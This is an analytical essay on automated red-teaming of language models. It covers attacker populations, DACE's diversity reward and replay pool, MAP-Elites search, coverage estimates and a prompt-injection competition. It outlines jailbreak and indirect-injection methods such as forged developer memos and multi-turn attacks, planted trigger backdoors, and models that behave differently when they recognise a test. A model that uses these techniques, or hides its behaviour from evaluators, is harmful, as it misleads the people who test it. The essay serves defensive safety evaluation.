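Prioritised opponent choice, which AlphaStar used, is a variant of averaging that takes less compute because it skips most of the opponents an agent already beats. AdvGame's results with averaged weights suggest that slow updates can help a great deal in practice, but averaging a network's weights isn't the same as averaging its strategies.

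A replay pool helps with forgetting but does much less to prevent cycling. Suppose the pool in the invented table holds E1, E2 and E3 in equal shares. D1, D2 and D3 all concede 0.5 on average, so training does not favor any of them, and whichever one it produces still concedes 0.9 to its best response. The pool helps only if the network can learn something like D4. The archives used in co-evolution research went further. Bighashdel and colleagues describe the 2003 "Nash memory", which keeps the strategies that make up an equilibrium among those found so far.

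Regularised learning tries to stop the circling without a population. The best-known example is DeepNash, which DeepMind built in 2022 for Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. DeepNash changes the reward for choosing an action a to

r − η log(π(a) / π_ref(a))

where r is the ordinary reward, π is the current policy, π_ref is a reference policy and η sets the strength of the penalty. A matching term for the opponent keeps the game zero-sum. Two ordinary learners in rock-paper-scissors circle around the equilibrium because each is always answering what the other did a moment ago. The penalty pulls them inwards until they settle. DeepNash then makes the settled policy the new reference and starts again, and in theory these resting points approach an equilibrium of the original game. Language-model training commonly uses a similar penalty, but often with a reference that never moves, so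 even in theory it would settle at an equilibrium of the penalised game and not the original one.

The end product matters because developers usually deploy one model, not a mixture. A single network can randomise, as DeepNash's does when choosing moves, but an ordinary reward model always gives the same answer the same score. Randomising also does little against an attacker who can retry. The equal mixture in the invented table lets through half of all attacks, so at least one of five independent attempts would succeed with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. For a chatbot open to the public, finding a D4 is therefore much more useful than mixing D1, D2 and D3 perfectly.

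### DACE: measuring collapse and forgetting

*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tries to keep both the attacker from narrowing to a few tricks and the defender from forgetting how to counter old ones. It extends MAGIC, which trains one attacker and one defender alternately.

They sort attacks into a grid of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles, such as role-play or deliberate misspelling, which makes 120 cells. If p is the distribution of attacks over the cells, strategy collapse means that

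H(p) / log 120

falls below a chosen threshold, with most attacks in a few cells. H is the entropy, so the ratio is 1 when the attacks are spread evenly and 0 when they all fall in one cell.

For forgetting, they take the attacks that worked at an earlier step t₀ and average the change in their success rates by a later step t:

F(t₀, t) = average of [success at t − success at t₀]

The defender has forgotten an attack if F, the attack's later success rate minus its rate when first found, exceeds a chosen tolerance. This definition misses the most obvious case, in which the defender learns to resist an attack and then loses some of that resistance. Suppose an attack succeeds 90% of the time when first found, 10% after the defender adapts, and 60% later. The defender has forgotten something, but F is 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3. It would be better to compare the later rate with the lowest rate reached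 in between.

### The diversity reward and the replay pool

DACE's attacker states which cell its attack belongs to and gets a bonus for making the archive of successful attacks more even:

bonus = (entropy gained by adding this attack) / (largest gain possible from any cell)

The bonus can't go below zero. An attack in the emptiest cell earns 1, however large the archive is, and an unsuccessful attack earns half as much as a successful one. An attacker could try to inflate its bonus by naming a rare cell but writing an attack that belongs in a common one, so Yu and colleagues had a separate classifier relabel 4,000 attacks at each of three stages. Its labels matched the attacker's on both harm and style for 94% to 96% of the attacks, and the mismatched attacks earned no more bonus than the others.

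The replay pool keeps counts for every stored attack, with s for successes and f for failures. Its estimate of how dangerous the attack still is equals

(1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

A new attack starts with one success and an estimated success rate of 0.67, while ten successes in ten trials would give 0.92. Each defender batch has 64 new attacks and 32 old ones. DACE chooses the old ones by randomly drawing a plausible success rate for each stored attack, using a wider range when there is less evidence, and replaying the attacks with the highest draws. It multiplies all the counts by 0.9 every round, so old evidence has less weight and DACE becomes more likely to retest an attack.

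Ignoring that decay, one failed replay lowers a new attack's estimate to 0.50 and a second lowers it to 0.40. DACE then deletes the attack, because its estimate is below 0.45 after more than two trials. This rule is more cautious than MACE's, which drops an attack as soon as the updated defender can stop it. It serves a similar purpose to ARA's buffer of old hacks. Replaying old attacks adds about 25% to the number of answers the models generate per round.

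### What each part of DACE does

Yu and colleagues removed parts of the system and trained Qwen2.5-7B again. The last two columns show how often attacks archived around step 100 or step 300 worked against the final defender of the same run.

| Version | WildJailbreak attack success | Grid cells filled at the end | Step-100 attacks | Step-300 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DACE | 6.8% | 100% | 7.3% | 8.1% |
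| No diversity reward | 15.0% | 34.7% | 9.4% | 11.7% |
| No replay pool | 16.0% | 99.1% | 24.5% | 12.8% |
| No warm-up examples for the attacker | 30.1% | 95.0% | 9.7% | 10.1% |
| MAGIC | 19.8% | – | – | – |

The second and third rows have almost the same overall result for different reasons. Without the diversity reward, the attacker used about a third of the grid, but the defender still resisted old attacks fairly well. Without the replay pool, the attacks stayed varied, but the oldest worked about twice as often as the newest. This is good evidence of forgetting, although these figures are current success rates, not the F defined by Yu and colleagues. The full system's defender had also trained on attacks from its own archive, so part of its advantage may be familiarity with those particular attacks.

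Adding replay to MAGIC without the grid or the diversity reward cut attack success only from 19.8% to 17.8%, and adding only the grid cut it to 19.3%. Each ablation is a single run. Across three runs of the main systems, attack success averaged 6.9% for DACE (standard deviation 0.7 points) and 19.7% for MAGIC (1.6 points), so the differences of eight or nine points in the table are probably real, but a two-point difference might be noise.

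A more serious problem, as with MAGIC, is that Qwen3Guard both supplied the training reward and scored these tests. Yu and colleagues rescored the main models with two other judges:

| Judge of WildJailbreak answers | MAGIC | DACE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 19.8% | 6.8% |
| WildGuard | 46.7% | 25.7% |
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 25.7% |

According to the DACE paper, the rates are no longer near zero when an independent judge scores the responses, but the ranking stays the same. On Qwen, however, GPT-4o's scores for the two systems are almost the same on this test, which the ablations use to measure overall safety. DACE's advantage is clearer against five automated attack methods. With GPT-4o as the judge, these attacks succeeded least often against DACE on all three models tested, and PAIR's success rate on Qwen was 17.8%, compared with 25.3% for MAGIC. Attacks spread over several messages still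 succeeded against DACE in 79.1% of cases, compared with 85.4% for MAGIC.

### Reading DACE's checkpoints

Yu and colleagues also published a cross-play matrix for DACE. Later attackers did better against every defender and later defenders did better against every attacker, with no sign of a cycle. Attacks succeeded between 1.56% and 3.44% of the time when the two sides came from the same round, and at most 1.88% of the time when the attacker was older. This is the right test, but the differences rest on few successful attacks. If they used HarmBench's standard set of 320 requests, 1.56% is 5 successes, 3.44% is 11 and 1.88% is 6. They also give no matching matrix for a run without the replay pool.

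Attackers can also lose ability during training. Yu and colleagues tested saved copies of the DACE and MAGIC attackers on four models that neither had trained against. The DACE attacker's average success rate rose from 63.5% at step 150 to 67.7% at step 300, while the MAGIC attacker's fell from 43.9% to 14.3%, well below the 33.5% achieved by a model with no attack training.

This decline doesn't look like cycling, because a cycling attacker should at least do well against its current opponent. Against MAGIC's own defender, the untrained model succeeded 10.5% of the time, the step-150 attacker 7.7%, and the step-300 attacker 3.8%, so a developer who kept only the last attacker would have discarded a much better one.

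## What the exploiters fail to reach

Saving old attackers and replaying old attacks helps only with tricks that some exploiter has already found. A population can miss a weakness because the rules don't allow the necessary move, the exploiters never come across it, they settle on an easier attack, or the referee doesn't detect the failure. A developer needs to know which reason applies, since more training might turn up a rare attack but won't give an exploiter a move the rules don't allow.

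### Four ways to miss a weakness

An exploiter that can send only one message cannot find an attack that needs several. Mitra (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, searched for attacks by combining ready-made strategies, including one labelled "multi-turn", but each attack was a single message, and the multi-turn ones were only worded as though they belonged to a longer conversation. Mitra points this out, but anyone who read only the category names would think the search had covered long conversations. To check for missing moves, a developer can list everything that a real user, or a model in training, could do to the target and compare the list with what the exploiters can do. The developer can then add each missing move in a short run to see how much it matters. The effect can be large, since even DACE's defender remained vulnerable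 to attacks spread over several messages.

Even when the rules allow an attack, the exploiter may get no feedback that points to it. Mitra's search scored a refusal at 0, an ambiguous answer at 0.4 and full compliance at 1. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, the best attack of every kind scored 0.4, so the search couldn't rank one above another. Mitra concludes only that this search had no rising scores to follow, not that the model is safe. Reinforcement learning has the same problem. Many attackers learn by comparing a group of attempts at the same task, so they learn nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. With groups of 16 and an attack that works once in a thousand attempts, about 98% of groups contain no success.

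When exploiters find no weaknesses, the developer can first check whether their scores varied much early in training. If the scores varied little, the failed search is weak evidence that the target is safe. The developer can then plant weaknesses of different rarity in a copy of the target. If the exploiters find one that shows up in one attempt in a hundred but miss one that shows up in one in ten thousand, the developer has a rough idea of how rare a weakness must be for the search to miss it.

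An exploiter that finds one kind of attack may not go on to find others. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacker in three separate runs and rewarded it only for success. Against the original defender, the attacker's first attempt worked on at most 4% of test requests at the start of training and 58% to 85% by the end. But the attacks it wrote for the same request became 37% to 39% closer together in meaning. Hypothetical or fictional framing accounted for 14% of successes early in training and 63% late. The defender was also learning, so training against a changing defender doesn't always prevent narrowing, although Tava ran no frozen defender for comparison.

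An exploiter that keeps using one attack can miss other weaknesses. To check for these, researchers can stop rewarding that attack and train the exploiter again. If its success rate recovers with a different kind of attack, the target has another weakness. Researchers found the ring attack in Go this way, after they had blocked the passing attack.

Finally, an exploiter may cause a real failure that the referee accepts. In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) mapped where Llama-3-8B gives unsafe answers, using two judge models to check for ten kinds of harm. They found 370 unsafe regions, but only 288 when they replaced the judges with an ordinary toxicity classifier, even though the search explored almost as much of the map. The classifier detected violent or hateful language well but was poor at detecting harmful content in a neutral, technical tone.

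To check the referee, people or an independent judge should read a random sample of the attempts it recorded as unsuccessful. Rechecking only the successes would reveal false alarms but not the successes the referee missed. Mitra read 50 responses and found that the automatic judge had got about 12% wrong, mostly by scoring ambiguous answers as refusals. It had never mistaken a refusal for compliance, so rechecking only the successes would have revealed no errors.

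### When different attacks are the same attack

A developer needs a measure of diversity to tell whether the exploiters' attacks have become less varied. The developer can compare results, counting two exploiters as different if they beat different targets, or compare behavior, such as the kind of harm an attack causes or the style it uses. The developer can also compare meaning by converting each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and measuring the distances between embeddings.

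Distances between embeddings are easy to use because nobody has to define categories, but they can mislead. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) argues that attacks can differ in wording and embedding without differing in style or in the harm they cause. Length also affects the distances. In Tava's experiment, longer attacks tended to be closer together, and attacks grew longer during training. Comparing only attacks of similar length reduced the measured loss of diversity to between 28% and 32%. The result also depends on when diversity is measured, because in two of the three runs it rose well above its starting level before falling.

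Categories avoid some of these problems, but the result depends on the formula. One choice is the normalised entropy that DACE uses. Another is the Gini–Simpson index, the chance that two randomly chosen attacks belong to different categories:

D = 1 − Σ p²

where p is each category's share of the attacks. If there are ten categories and the attacks are split evenly between two of them, D is 0.5, more than half of its maximum of 0.9. The normalised entropy is only 0.30 out of a possible 1, which better reflects the eight empty categories. *ASPIRE* (2026), a system for testing AI agents, reports both figures for the consequences of an attack, its method and the place where the attacker inserts it.

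A population can score well on all of these measures while exploiting only one flaw. Suppose an agent obeys any text that seems to come from its developer. One exploiter forges a memo, another a settings file and a third an error message, and each causes a different kind of damage. The attacks differ in wording, method and consequences, but they all rely on the agent's obedience to text that looks like its developer's.

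*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case from a public competition on indirect prompt injection. It found 63 successful attacks that were nearly copies of one template, and they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. They would look like a broad collection of weaknesses if sorted by scenario and consequence. Checks for duplicates don't fully solve this. Tava counted two attacks as near-duplicates if their embeddings were almost identical, but notes that paraphrases of one template can escape such a check.

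A better test is to train a copy of the target to resist one attack and see which of the others stop working. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) similarly suggests counting a failure as new if the existing fixes wouldn't prevent it. This measures the number of repairs a developer needs, which may exceed the number of ideas an attacker needs, as with the many versions of the ring trick in Go.

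### Searching for the best attack of every kind

Quality-diversity search makes variety part of the search itself. Instead of looking for the best attack overall, it looks for the best attack of each kind. The standard method, MAP-Elites, works as follows:

1. Choose a few features of an attack and divide their possible values into a grid.
2. Pick a stored attack at random and change it.
3. Try the new attack on the target, score the result and find the attack's cell in the grid.
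4. Keep the attack if its cell is empty or if it beats the attack already stored there.

When a search keeps the best attack of each kind, a weak attack can survive and may later lead to a strong one. An ordinary search would discard it. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a single score for harmfulness can keep selecting the same family of attacks.

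Munshi and colleagues used MAP-Elites to make their maps. One axis of each map measures how indirectly a prompt makes its request, and the other measures how much authority the speaker claims. Each axis has 25 levels, which gives 625 cells. Each search had 15,000 attempts, as did PAIR, which refines one attack at a time.

| Target | Cells filled by MAP-Elites | Unsafe cells, MAP-Elites | Cells filled by PAIR | Unsafe cells, PAIR |
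|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 63% | 370 | 61% | 291 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 36% | 146 | 63% | 73 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 72% | 0 | 59% | 0 |

MAP-Elites found more unsafe cells than PAIR on both of the weaker models, but 370 unsafe cells aren't 370 separate flaws. On Llama-3-8B, 94% of the filled cells were unsafe, so the simplest explanation is that the model gives harmful answers however people ask. An empty cell also doesn't mean that no such attack exists, since on GPT-OSS-20B MAP-Elites filled just over a third of the grid and PAIR filled nearly two thirds.

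Munshi and colleagues found no unsafe cells for GPT-5-Mini, which clearly did better than the other two models, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. They counted a cell as unsafe only if its score was above 0.50, and the model's cells averaged 0.47, so much of the map could have counted as unsafe under a slightly lower threshold. Every method they tried on this model also peaked at exactly 0.50, which may partly reflect how they combined the judges' scores. GPT-5-Mini also wrote the variations on the prompts, so it was in effect attacking itself, and the search may have missed attacks it couldn't generate.

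Wang and colleagues bring the method closer to an exploiter population. They train several specialised attackers, reward each for producing a requested combination of harm and style, and use a grid to store training examples. They report 27.63% better coverage of these combinations than earlier methods. This figure measures coverage of the grid, not of the target's weaknesses. Even a full grid can miss a weakness that depends on something the grid has no dimension for, such as the length of the conversation.

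### What a developer can estimate

If each training run has an independent 5% chance of finding a particular weakness, 20 runs will all miss it about 36% of the time, and the developer needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of finding it.

Runs that share a starting point can do much worse than runs from different ones. Suppose half of all starting points give a 10% chance of finding the weakness and the other half give no chance. A run from a random starting point still succeeds 5% of the time. But if all 59 runs use the same starting point, they will miss the weakness about half the time, even with a different random seed for each run, because half of the starting points can't lead to it.

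A different calculation uses the finds themselves. Suppose that a population has produced 200 successful attacks and that 30 of them are the only example of their kind. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next find will be a new kind is

(kinds seen exactly once) / (total finds) = 30 / 200 = 15%

This works because exactly 30 of the 200 finds would each have been new to someone who had seen the other 199.

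The estimate depends on how the developer groups the finds. If 20 of the 30 are rewordings of attacks already on the list, it falls to 5%. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that paraphrases inflate the estimate when the grouping method treats them as separate kinds.

The formula also assumes that every discovery comes from a process that doesn't change, which isn't true while exploiters are learning. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied this kind of estimate to software testing and warned that a search guided by its own results can discover many new kinds at once. An exploiter that has just found a new family of attacks may do the same. It is safer to freeze the exploiters and then collect a fresh sample of their attacks.

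A developer who keeps checking the estimated chance of seeing a new kind of failure, and stops testing once it looks low enough, will tend to stop when the estimate is low by luck. Li and colleagues provide an upper bound on that chance that remains valid however often the developer checks it. They tested it on about 5,000 records of people using coding agents, in which a language model had identified 538 kinds of failure. It took an average of 3,045 sessions to show, at 95% confidence, that the next session had less than a 10% chance of containing a new kind of failure, even though that chance was only about 15% at the start.

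Those sessions assumed a perfect judge. Li and colleagues also tested a cheaper judge, correcting for its mistakes with verified labels on a random sample of its decisions. This cut the number of verified labels from 3,045 to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943. The trade is worthwhile if people's time costs more than running the agent.

Neither calculation covers a weakness that no exploiter in the population can reach. The first assumes that each run has a 5% chance of finding the weakness, but if the chance is zero, even a million runs will miss it. The Good–Turing estimate applies only to the next find by the same exploiters, under the same rules and referee. If those exploiters can send only single messages, the estimate could fall to zero while every weakness that needs a long conversation remained undiscovered. It also doesn't measure how bad the next find would be. Li and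 colleagues acknowledge that no amount of sampling can bound the expected harm if an extremely rare failure could do unlimited damage.

### People and outside exploiters as a check

The obvious way to look for weaknesses that an exploiter population can't reach is to bring in attackers who don't share its starting points. The competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe is the largest recent example. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

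For every model, the number of successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, without levelling off. Many of these successes reused a method that already worked, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that people kept finding new weaknesses. A count of new kinds of attack over time would be a better measure of that.

Dziemian and colleagues identified five templates that worked across several scenarios and models with minimal changes. Four of them came from one person each. Without those four people, the competition might have missed all four templates, and a different group might well have found others. So a large number of participants doesn't guarantee good coverage, and recruiting people with different backgrounds may be better than adding more people with similar ones.

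The choice of target also affected how well attacks transferred. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while those that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus. An exploiter population that trains only against weak targets may therefore learn attacks that reveal little about a strong model's weaknesses. This supports including robust models among the targets, as GPT-Red's training did.

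The competition also limited each attacker to one turn and to inserting text in one place. The judges scored each attack only once, even though successful attacks didn't always work when repeated. But participants could see the conversation and the exact action they had to cause, which real attackers usually can't. People are useful as a check on trained exploiters because they search differently, even though they don't always find more. GPT-Red, for example, found attacks in far more of its test scenarios than people had.

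A developer can roughly estimate an exploiter population's coverage by comparing its finds with those of outsiders. If outsiders find 20 kinds of weakness and the population had already found 12 of them, the population covers about 60% of the weaknesses that outsiders can find. This figure usually overestimates total coverage, because both groups tend to find the easy weaknesses.

New automated attackers can serve the same purpose at lower cost. In *AGENTICRED* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026), a language model designs whole attack systems, tests them and builds on the best. On a standard set of harmful requests, these systems succeeded against Llama-2-7B 96% of the time, compared with 60% for the best earlier method tested. A developer relying on the earlier method would have thought the model resisted two fifths of the requests. The 96% figure may be somewhat too high, because the judge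 counted as harmful a quarter of the answers that people considered harmless.

### Will scale close the gap?

The best argument for scale is that exploiters only have to find the weaknesses that a real attacker, or a model in training, could find. If a developer gives its exploiters the same moves and more computing power than anyone else will use, whatever they miss should be hard for others to find too. This is especially plausible for reward hacking, where the developer knows roughly how much optimisation the reward model will face.

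Broader environments and stronger attackers both seem to help. In *SIRAJ*, Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) start from a list of an agent's tools and have a language model write test cases for the different things that could go wrong. This produced about 2.5 times as much variety in harmful outcomes as simpler approaches, and about twice as much in the sequences of tools the agent used. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter attacker that beat the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, so good training can matter more than size.

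A stronger exploiter also makes a failed search more informative. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the example of a procedure that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails once, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. It could take about 4,400 ordinary test prompts to get as much evidence about whether a model causes harm once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000. The strength of the evidence depends on the difference between the two success rates, so an exploiter that beats safe and unsafe models equally often provides no evidence when it fails.

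More computing power mostly helps exploiters find weaknesses that they could reach but haven't come across. It doesn't let them make moves that the rules forbid, and it doesn't correct a faulty referee. Someone has to notice those problems before they can be fixed.

Some weaknesses would be out of reach even for a much larger search. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it reads a particular sequence of ten words. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ such sequences. If getting nine words right has no more effect than getting none right, the exploiter can't find the sequence one word at a time, and a million times more computing power makes almost no difference. Someone who planted the trigger would already know it, so the argument that attackers face the same difficulty doesn't apply. Failures that nobody planted can also be too rare to test for. Kaur calculates that if the failure rate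 is below about 1 in 72,000, even 100,000 trials without a failure favor a rate half as high by a factor of less than two.

Larger exploiters may also share more of the target's blind spots, particularly if developers build the attacker, the target and the referee from the same few models. Reward models already share errors for this reason. A bigger population of similar models would then mostly repeat the same searches, but the extra runs would make the target look better tested than it is.

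The hardest case is a target that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Kaur notes that if a model detects a test and uses one strategy throughout, the results show only that strategy, however many trials are run. Adding exploiters to an environment the model already recognises would therefore only collect more examples of its test behaviour. More realistic environments could make tests harder to recognise, and records of ordinary use could show whether the model behaves the same way elsewhere.
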